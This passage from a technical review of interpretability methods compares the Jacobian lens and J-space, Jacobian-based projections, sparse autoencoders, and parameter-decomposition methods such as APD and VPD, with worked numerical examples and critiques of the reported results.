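Bushnaq and colleagues tested no model larger than GPT-2 Small, but other researchers have since measured how hidden layers affect the final layer in much larger models. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, testing it mainly on the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the global interaction basis (GIB), the lens starts from the Jacobian J between a hidden layer and the final one, but it averages J itself, whereas GIB averages JᵀJ. The lens also labels directions with words from the model's vocabulary.

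### Reading an activation as a list of words

The lens averages the derivatives over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and over every pair of positions where a change at the first can affect the second:

J̄ = mean over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final(t′)/∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the hidden layer's activation at position t. The result is one square matrix for each hidden layer. Multiplying an activation by J̄ estimates what it contributes to the final layer in an average context, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns this estimate into a score for every token:

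lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J̄h))

The norm is the model's usual final normalisation. Sorting the scores gives a list of the words the activation makes more likely, now or later in the text.

Each token also has its own direction in the hidden layer. If u is the token's row of W_U, its score before normalisation is u·(J̄h) = (J̄ᵀu)·h, so its direction is J̄ᵀu, which is u pulled back from the final layer. These directions are the rows of W_U J̄. For example, suppose J̄ has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and the tokens A, B and C have the unembedding rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Their directions in the hidden layer are (1, 2), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the activation (1, 1) gives scores of 3 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

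The older logit lens applies W_U directly to hidden activations, which amounts to replacing J̄ with the identity. It works well in late layers, where little computation remains. The tuned lens uses a linear map at each layer, trained to predict the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues compared both with the Jacobian lens on six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate step. The Jacobian lens revealed that step best on all six sets, although it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of the intermediate step.

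The method isn't very sensitive to its settings. Holding attention patterns fixed or looking only at later tokens gave similar results, and ten prompts were enough to beat both older lenses. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes added noise.

### J-space

A language model has far more tokens than residual-stream dimensions, so the token directions form an overcomplete set, and the token with the highest score may not give the simplest description. In the example, (1, 1) scores highest for A, but it points exactly in C's direction, so C alone describes it completely.

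Gurnee and colleagues therefore approximate each activation as a combination of a few token directions, usually at most 25, each with a nonnegative strength. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space. It isn't a subspace, because different directions can be active on different inputs, and together the directions may span the layer's whole activation space.

The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance, so a method that ranks directions by variance would be unlikely to single out the J-space directions.

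### Swapping an unspoken step

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers fit the activation with two token directions, swapped their strengths and left everything else unchanged. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

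On 50 questions of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time on both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concepts to work out the answer. If the direction for "spider" simply contained some of the direction for "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

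The lens selects these directions for their effect on the output, so that effect is partly expected. A stronger test starts with vectors found without the lens. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from prompts that implied the same unspoken concept, then split the vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically contained only 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when they also held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values. This is good evidence that a part of the vector with a small share of the variance can have most of the effect on an answer.

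The swaps work better for some concepts than for others. The researchers also asked several questions about the same country, such as its capital, language and continent, and swapped that country for another. The model gave the right answer for the new country in 42 of 48 cases, while similar swaps of number words succeeded in none of 48. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the directions for number words may differ from the ones it uses to calculate.

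Some variables that the model uses don't appear in the lens. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but character counts appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked how long a line was. In other tests, a word appeared in the lens even though the task didn't depend on it. After a passage in Spanish, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer about which language it was, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote Spanish.

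### The layers where the lens works

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. Before about layer 38, the lens gives mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, it often shows concepts that are in neither the input nor the immediate output, and the top word tends to persist over several tokens. In the last few layers, its top words are mainly predictions of the next token. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, first 21 and then 42 reached the top of the lens's word list, and the answer, 49, followed in the final layers.

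The noise in early layers could mean that those layers contain no concepts the model could put into words, or that they do but the average Jacobian misses them. One experiment looked for a change between layers without using the lens. It replaced a country's name with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the proportions. From about layer 38, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This suggests that the model's processing does change at that depth, but early layers could still contain concepts that the averaging hides.

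### Averaging before or after squaring

For a direction v, GIB's importance matrix measures the mean squared effect of a small step along v. Writing each input's Jacobian as the average J̄ plus a deviation from it splits this quantity into two parts:

mean of ‖Jv‖² = ‖J̄v‖² + mean of ‖(J − J̄)v‖²

The average Jacobian keeps only the first part. The second part, the variation between inputs, is never negative, so any direction with a large average effect also has a large mean squared effect. But a direction can have a large mean squared effect and a small average effect. The table below gives four cases for a step of length 1.

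| Effect on the final layer | Squared average effect | Mean squared effect |
|---|---|---|
| +1 on every input | 1 | 1 |
| +1 on half the inputs, −1 on the rest | 0 | 1 |
| +10 on 1% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.01 | 1 |
| +1 on a different output entry in each of 100 equally common contexts | 0.01 | 1 |

GIB would rank all four directions equally if the activations varied equally along them. The average Jacobian keeps the effect of the first in full, loses that of the second and shrinks those of the other two. An effect can therefore shrink or disappear in the average because its opposite signs cancel, because it is rare, or because it reaches different outputs in different contexts.

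This loss is useful for the lens. A representation of a spider might make "8" more likely in one prompt and "web" in another, while making "spider" more likely whenever the model might output the animal's name. Averaging shrinks the effects specific to one prompt and keeps the effect on "spider", which is shared across prompts. Gurnee and colleagues say they average for essentially this reason, to separate what the model is generally disposed to output from how it uses a concept in one context.

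The same loss would harm a method meant to find every direction that affects the output. Suppose the output is 0.5f₁ + f₂ in half the contexts and 0.5f₁ − f₂ in the other half, where f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance 1. The average Jacobian is (0.5, 0), which gives f₂ no weight, although dropping f₂ would remove 80% of the output's variance. GIB's importance matrix is diag(0.25, 1), so GIB ranks f₂ first.

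The absence of whitening matters less for reading activations than for choosing which directions to keep. Multiplying the hidden layer by an invertible matrix R changes the activation h to Rh and the average Jacobian J̄ to J̄R⁻¹, so J̄h and the list of words stay the same.

### Keeping only the sensitive directions

In *Shaped SAEs*, Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (October 2026) used the average Jacobian, J̄, to choose which directions to keep. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. They estimated J̄ from 1,000 prompts of up to 64 tokens and took its singular value decomposition. They projected activations onto the 1,536 right singular vectors with the largest singular values, which they call "live", and discarded the other 768 directions, which they call "quiet".

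This amounts to ranking directions by J̄ᵀJ̄, which leaves out the variation between inputs, and the method doesn't whiten the activations first. The method could therefore discard f₂ in the example above, or a direction with a small average derivative along which the activations vary widely.

The researchers first tested the projected activations by themselves, at layers 12 and 20 of the model's 26. The SAEBench benchmark has 36 yes-or-no classification tasks, on material such as product reviews, news and computer code. For each task, a simple classifier uses only the 1 to 32 coordinates that best separate the two classes. The projected activations gave higher accuracy than the originals at both layers, whether the researchers kept 768, 1,152, 1,536 or 1,792 directions. The paper plots the accuracies without listing them, so the exact gain is hard to determine. On SAE Probes, a broader benchmark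 with 113 datasets, the projection made little difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20.

As Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues point out, a projection can't add information, only make some of the existing information easier to find in a few coordinates. They report no comparison with random directions or the top principal components, so it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from using the Jacobian. A comparison with GIB would show whether whitening and squaring before averaging select better directions.

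The quiet directions also affect the model's predictions. The researchers measured how much worse the model predicts text when its activation at one layer is set to zero, and how much of that increase in loss is avoided by using the projected activation instead. The projected activation avoided 95% of the increase at layer 12 and 92% at layer 20. Discarding the quiet third of the directions therefore causes 5–8% of the increase, a substantial share for directions that supposedly have little effect. Some of them may have effects that cancel or occur only in certain contexts. The projection also removes the activations' mean along the quiet directions, so part of the increase could come from losing a constant that later layers depend on. Restoring only that mean would test this second explanation.

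Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues then combined the projection with a new kind of sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rebuilds each activation from a few entries of a learned dictionary. On SAEBench, their SAE beat the existing SAEs they compared it with, whether or not they projected the activations first. In their summary, they report that projection helped slightly when the classifier could use very few features and not at all when it could use more. In their detailed results, however, projection made little difference in most settings but helped consistently at layer 12 with 80 active dictionary entries, regardless of how many features the classifier used. In either case, most of the improvement came from the new SAE. On SAE Probes, the new SAE improved only marginally on the older ones, with or without projection.

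The projected version also lost more of the model's performance. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, the version without projection avoided 97–99% of the loss, while the projected version avoided 89–94%. Adding the exact quiet part back raised the projected version's figure to 99%. For anyone who wants to explain the model's predictions, projection sacrifices a lot of performance for a small gain in classification.

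### Ranking by mean squared effect

The neutrino study described earlier, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, averages JᵀJ as GIB does, so a direction that raises the prediction on some events and lowers it on others still counts as important. The study requires directions to reappear in held-out data, which guards against sampling noise but also makes rare effects harder to detect. A direction that matters for only one event can't reappear in data without that event. A direction can also reappear reliably without corresponding to anything a person could name, so directions that replicate still need to be interpreted.

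### How much carries over to the interaction basis

None of these studies tests GIB on a language model. The Jacobian lens results support one of GIB's premises, that a direction's variance can be a poor guide to its effect, but they don't show that GIB would find the directions responsible for the effects. The logit lens captures much of the same content in later layers without a Jacobian, so some of the Jacobian lens's success must come from using the vocabulary to choose and label directions.

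The results also make it less likely that GIB could reduce a layer of a large model to a few directions. From about layer 38, the token directions spread out to span most of the residual stream. When GIB measures effects on the logits, its importance matrix equals the sum of vvᵀ over all token directions v, plus a term for the variation between inputs. This term can't cancel the sum, so GIB would have to keep at least the space that the token directions span. There are also too many token directions for a basis to give each its own axis, as with the three features 120 degrees apart.

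The lens might still help to interpret GIB's features, since it can turn any direction into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues did this with the features of sparse autoencoders. Excluding features that simply predict the next token, at most about 15% of the dictionary at any layer gave lists sharply concentrated on a few tokens. The lens might therefore leave most of GIB's features unlabelled, including any whose effects cancel in the average.

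Computing J̄ and the mean of JᵀJ on the same prompts would identify such features. A direction with a large mean squared effect but a small mean effect influences the output in a way the lens can't show. The comparison would be most informative before layer 38. If many directions there have effects that cancel, the averaging causes at least some of the noise in the early layers. If the mean squared effects also lie in a small subspace, the early layers probably influence the output through only a few directions.

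## Learning more directions than dimensions, or decomposing the weights

When a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, every basis mixes some of them together. One approach is to learn a dictionary with more directions than dimensions. Another is to decompose the network's weights instead of its activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one wide hidden layer that learns to copy its input. For an activation x, it computes

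s = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the directions in the dictionary, and each entry of s gives the strength of one direction on this input. The usual training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ sᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the copy, and the second pushes most entries of s to zero. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k largest entries of s.

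An SAE can separate the three features 120 degrees apart, which no basis of the plane can do. Suppose the SAE has no biases, and a, b and c are both the rows of W_enc and the columns of W_dec. When only a is active, its dot products with the three rows are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns these into (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly a.

Unlike a basis, this approach does not reconstruct activations exactly. If a and b are both active, the same encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the decoder returns only half of the activation. The sparsity penalty also adds error. For a single feature of strength 1, the loss (1 − s)² + λs is lowest at s = 1 − λ/2, so a penalty of λ = 0.2 shrinks the feature by 10%.

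The coordinates also stop being unique. Because a, b and c add to zero, the strengths (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) describe the same activation, so the strengths we get depend on what the encoder has learned. They also depend on the size of the dictionary, because larger dictionaries tend to split a feature into several narrower ones. A large enough dictionary could have a separate entry for every data point.

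Finally, SAEs have no closed-form solution. They are trained by gradient descent, so their features can change with the random starting point, the sparsity penalty and the learning rate. PCA and the interaction bases are computed from eigenvectors, so the same data gives the same answer unless eigenvalues repeat.

### Training on the final output

The usual SAE loss counts an error equally in every direction, whether or not later layers respond to that direction. It therefore shares PCA's weakness of spending capacity on variance that nothing uses. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the reconstruction error with a measure of the effect on the output. They put x̂ into the network in place of x, ran the remaining layers, and trained the SAE on

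KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ sᵢ

where y is the network's original prediction and ŷ is its prediction with the SAE inserted. The network's own weights stay fixed.

End-to-end training is close to the idea behind the global interaction basis (GIB). For a small reconstruction error e, the KL divergence is approximately ½ eᵀJᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Je, where J is the Jacobian to the logits and p is the vector of predicted probabilities. The matrix Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J is one input's contribution to GIB's importance matrix with KL weights. GIB averages these matrices before choosing directions, whereas end-to-end training uses each one on its own input. End-to-end training also accounts for errors too large for derivatives to describe. In the earlier example, replacing 5 with 0 changes the output from 2 to 1, so end-to-end training penalizes an SAE for dropping the feature that is always −5 or 5, which GIB would drop.

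The risk is that the later layers produce the right output through different computations from those in the original model. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a third version of the SAE that also penalises the mean squared error in the activations at every later layer. It has no such penalty at the SAE's own layer, so it can still discard directions that the later layers don't use.

They compared three SAEs that reduced GPT-2 Small's performance by similar amounts when each was inserted in the residual stream before the attention block of layer 6. All three started with 46,080 dictionary entries, 60 times the width of the stream.

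| Training target | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Final output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Final output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output cut the number of active features by more than half. Part of this advantage comes from the measure used in the table, which is nearly the same quantity that the end-to-end SAEs optimise. Braun and colleagues argue that explanations should explain performance, so it makes sense to optimise for it directly. This supports using the measure, but it isn't evidence that the network uses the features. The purely end-to-end SAE had much larger errors than the standard one at every later layer, and its features were not robust across random seeds.

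The third version is more convincing. Its errors in the later layers were about as small as the standard SAE's, and its features were at least as interpretable according to automated scoring. Its directions were also slightly less clustered, which suggests that some of the fine distinctions in a standard dictionary help rebuild the activation without mattering to the output. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the standard SAE a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably close the gap.

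*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the final output, but it applies an SAE to effects instead of activations. Its method, CODEC, uses integrated gradients to calculate how much each channel of an image classifier contributes to the score of the top-ranked class. (A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image.) The SAE then finds "modes", sets of channels that tend to contribute together.

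On ResNet-50 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, CODEC's contribution modes correlated better with the image classes than activation modes did, especially in the intermediate layers. This is partly expected, because CODEC measures contributions to the predicted class's score, which brings in information about the class. A removal test gives better evidence. Disabling a class required removing fewer channels when they were chosen from contribution modes than when they were chosen from activation modes. For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy and left other classes largely unaffected. CODEC is useful for finding which existing units produce an output, but its modes are patterns of contributions and don't provide new coordinates for the activation.

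### Sparse connections across one layer

None of these methods tries to simplify the connections between features in neighbouring layers, which was the aim of the local interaction basis (LIB). Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, pursue that aim with overcomplete dictionaries. They train one SAE on the input x of an MLP and another on its output y. If J holds the derivatives of the output SAE's features with respect to the input SAE's features, the loss is

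MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

Each SAE keeps only its k largest features, so the loss needs no separate penalty on their strengths.

The absolute values in the last term make the penalty directly favour sparse interactions. Suppose J has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each input feature affects one output feature. Rotating the input axes by 45 degrees gives rows of (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71), so every input feature affects every output feature. The rotation raises the sum of the absolute values from 2 to 2.83 but leaves the sum of the squares at 2. LIB's importance matrix averages squared derivatives, whose total is the same after any rotation.

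With 32,000 features in each dictionary and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the Jacobians J have about a trillion entries, too many to compute in full. But if k = 32, only 32 × 32 = 1,024 of them can be nonzero for each token, and Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that computes these with three matrix multiplications. On the small model Pythia-70m, training a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes. One ordinary SAE took 33 minutes, so the penalty adds only about 6 minutes to training a pair.

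On the larger Pythia-410m, a penalty of λ = 0.5 greatly reduced the number of large derivatives. The SAEs preserved the model's predictions almost as well as ordinary SAEs and had similar automated interpretability scores. Stronger penalties damaged the reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't know why.

They also ran the method on transformers with random weights. The derivatives were sparser in the trained model, and the penalty made a larger relative difference there. This is encouraging, since automated interpretability scores in other work were similar for trained and random transformers.

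A large change in an input feature could have a large effect even where the derivative is near zero, so Farnik and colleagues lowered individual input features by 1, a big change when the median active value is 2.5. The derivative predicted the size of the response almost exactly for 97.7% of feature pairs. In the exceptions they examined, the output feature had often switched off. The test changes one feature at a time, so it gives little evidence about how the MLP responds when many features change together.

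The penalty also applies to each token separately, so a feature could affect two others in one context and two different ones in the next, and end up with many connections over the whole dataset. LIB had the same problem in the earlier example where two features swapped roles between contexts. The method currently covers a single MLP and no attention layers. The published code handles GPT-2-style MLPs, but most recent language models use a gated design.

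### Comparisons with simpler representations

The LIB researchers had only a subjective impression that SAE features were easier to interpret than LIB features. There is better evidence that SAE features are easier to interpret than neurons, including human studies and automated measures cited by Farnik and colleagues. SAEs have a more mixed record on benchmarks that test how useful their features are.

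SAEs do well on SAEBench's classification tasks, where the new SAE from Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues beat both older SAEs and the raw activations of Gemma-2-2B. The test suits SAEs because the classifier uses only a few coordinates, selected from 16,384 dictionary entries instead of 2,304 raw ones. The result shows that an SAE concentrates a concept in a few entries, but not that it contains anything a classifier with access to the whole activation would miss.

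SAEs have less of an advantage on the SAE Probes benchmark. According to Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues, the original study found that SAEs did not consistently beat raw activations or simple baselines, including when data was scarce, labels were noisy or the test data differed from the training data. They say better SAEs, including theirs, have since answered these objections. That claim seems too strong, because their own SAE gained only marginally on this benchmark. At layer 20, an existing design called a Matryoshka SAE beat theirs when both had 40 active features.

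They also summarise two benchmarks that go beyond classification. MIB tests whether a method can locate the variables a model uses to compute its answers. SAE features were not uniformly better at this than other representations. AxBench tests how well a method detects a concept and steers the model's behaviour with it. Simple methods without an SAE were highly competitive on these tasks. Supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples of the concept, outperformed SAEs on both benchmarks.

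SAEs seem to do worse than other methods mainly when the researcher already knows what to look for. A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can reasonably search for it directly. An SAE needs no labels, and Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues cite an argument from 2026 that its main use is to discover concepts nobody thought to test for. Benchmarks built from known labels can't measure this kind of discovery well. The Gemma tests also don't settle how SAEs compare with PCA, since they don't include principal components.

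### Dividing the weights instead

Several of the researchers behind LIB, including Bushnaq and Heimersheim, stopped decomposing activations altogether. An SAE describes the results of a layer's computation, and one still has to work out how the weights produced them. In January 2025, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed decomposing the weights directly. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), treats all of the network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of components. It has three aims:

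- The components should add up to the original weights. The method penalises the mean squared difference between the weights and the sum of the components.
- Few components should be needed on any one input. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the top few, and penalises any change in the output.
- Each component should be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers. The ideal measure is the rank of its matrices, but rank is hard to optimise, so the method penalises their singular values raised to a power below 1.

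The example of three features in a plane shows how this deals with superposition. Three ReLU neurons detect these features, and their weight matrix has rows a, b and c. The matrix is the sum of three rank-one components, each of which keeps one row and sets the other two to zero. When feature a is active, the component that keeps row a gives the right output alone, because the other two neurons should be off. A singular value decomposition could not find all three components, because a matrix with two columns has at most two nonzero singular values.

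APD extends the degeneracy argument behind GIB, which concerns changes to the weights that have no effect on any of the data. APD is meant to identify parts of the weights that have no effect on the current input. Braun and colleagues also expect its components to exclude the same unused directions that GIB discards.

They tested APD on three toy networks with known mechanisms:

- The first was the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the components' directions matched the true ones with an average cosine of 0.996, though they were about 6% too short.
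- The second computed 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. APD found a component for each function, although some components also took on part of a second one.
- The third computed the same functions with its 50 neurons divided between two layers. APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

The last result is the most distinctive, because a basis or dictionary for a single layer could not represent a mechanism spread over two layers. But Braun and colleagues often had to tune the settings extensively to recover the right answer. In a smaller version of the first network, they also had to change how the method estimates importance. Researchers studying a real language model would have no known answer to guide such tuning.

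Memory is another obstacle, because each component has as many entries as the network has weights. Splitting GPT-2 Small's 85 million parameters into 10,000 components would take 850 billion numbers, or about 3.4 terabytes. Braun and colleagues respond that training SAEs on every layer and then working out the connections might take even more resources, but they offer no measurements. The method's gradients can also miss an important component when a softmax is saturated. Finally, the method may count a mechanism spread over two layers as more complex than the same mechanism in one layer, so it isn't fully independent of how the network arranges its computation.

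### Smaller pieces and harder tests

A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), uses less memory by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece is a product uvᵀ, where v is the direction it reads from the layer's input and u is the direction it writes to the output. For a matrix of 768 × 3,072 weights, a piece takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can still handle superposition. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes and extends SPD.

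SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a second network, which learns to predict the importance g of each piece at each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A piece with g = 1 therefore stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can be multiplied by any number from 0 to 1.

Random strengths are a stricter test than removing all the unimportant pieces at once. Suppose one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, so both might seem unimportant under the simpler test. But removing only one changes the output by 3, which shows that both are in use.

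The same rule discourages feature splitting. Suppose the network multiplies a feature by 1 everywhere, and a decomposition uses one piece for this in context A and another in context B. Each piece has to multiply the feature by 1 on its own, so together they multiply it by 2. The method allows a leftover term, here −1, that makes the sum match the true weights, but it also varies this term at random. In context A, the output would then change with the random strengths of the other piece and the leftover term.

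The Goodfire method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the strengths that do the most damage. It also penalises pieces that are important on many inputs, because two unrelated computations can sometimes fit into a single rank-one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model they had trained themselves. Of the 38,912 pieces they allowed, 9,972 stayed in use, and an average of 205 mattered at each token.

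Many of these pieces are easy to describe. In the second attention layer, for example, one responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Pieces in this layer usually span several attention heads, which may explain why single heads are often hard to interpret. The researchers also used these findings to edit the weights by hand and change how the model predicts emoticons.

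VPD avoided feature splitting in practice. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from above). In the same test on transcoders, which are wide sparse networks trained to imitate a model's MLPs, the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size. This is good evidence that the number of pieces VPD uses reflects something about the model and not just how many pieces are available.

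It is less clear how well the pieces explain the model's behaviour. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance at each token raises the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, an increase in perplexity of about 26%. That is a large error, but it comes from replacing all 24 weight matrices at once, whereas the edge tests on GPT-2 Small changed one step at a time.

A bigger problem was that longer searches found much more damaging combinations. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160 steps, compared with 67.2 when every weight matrix is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't be desirable, but a decomposition that fails this badly doesn't meet the aim of letting any combination of unimportant pieces be removed.

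For the same number of active parts, VPD increased the model's loss less than transcoders trained in the usual way. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders usually train on each layer's activations. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave both the same objective, VPD no longer had a clear lead, although it held up better on objectives it had not trained on. A language model judged VPD's pieces to be about as coherent as standard transcoder features when the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

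A more basic objection, which Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge, is that parameter decomposition assumes a network consists of separate mechanisms, only some of which it uses on each input. This may not be true outside toy models. They report signs that some pieces still take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input along v is strongly positive or strongly negative. Their model is also small, with about 28 million non-embedding parameters, a third as many as GPT-2 Small.
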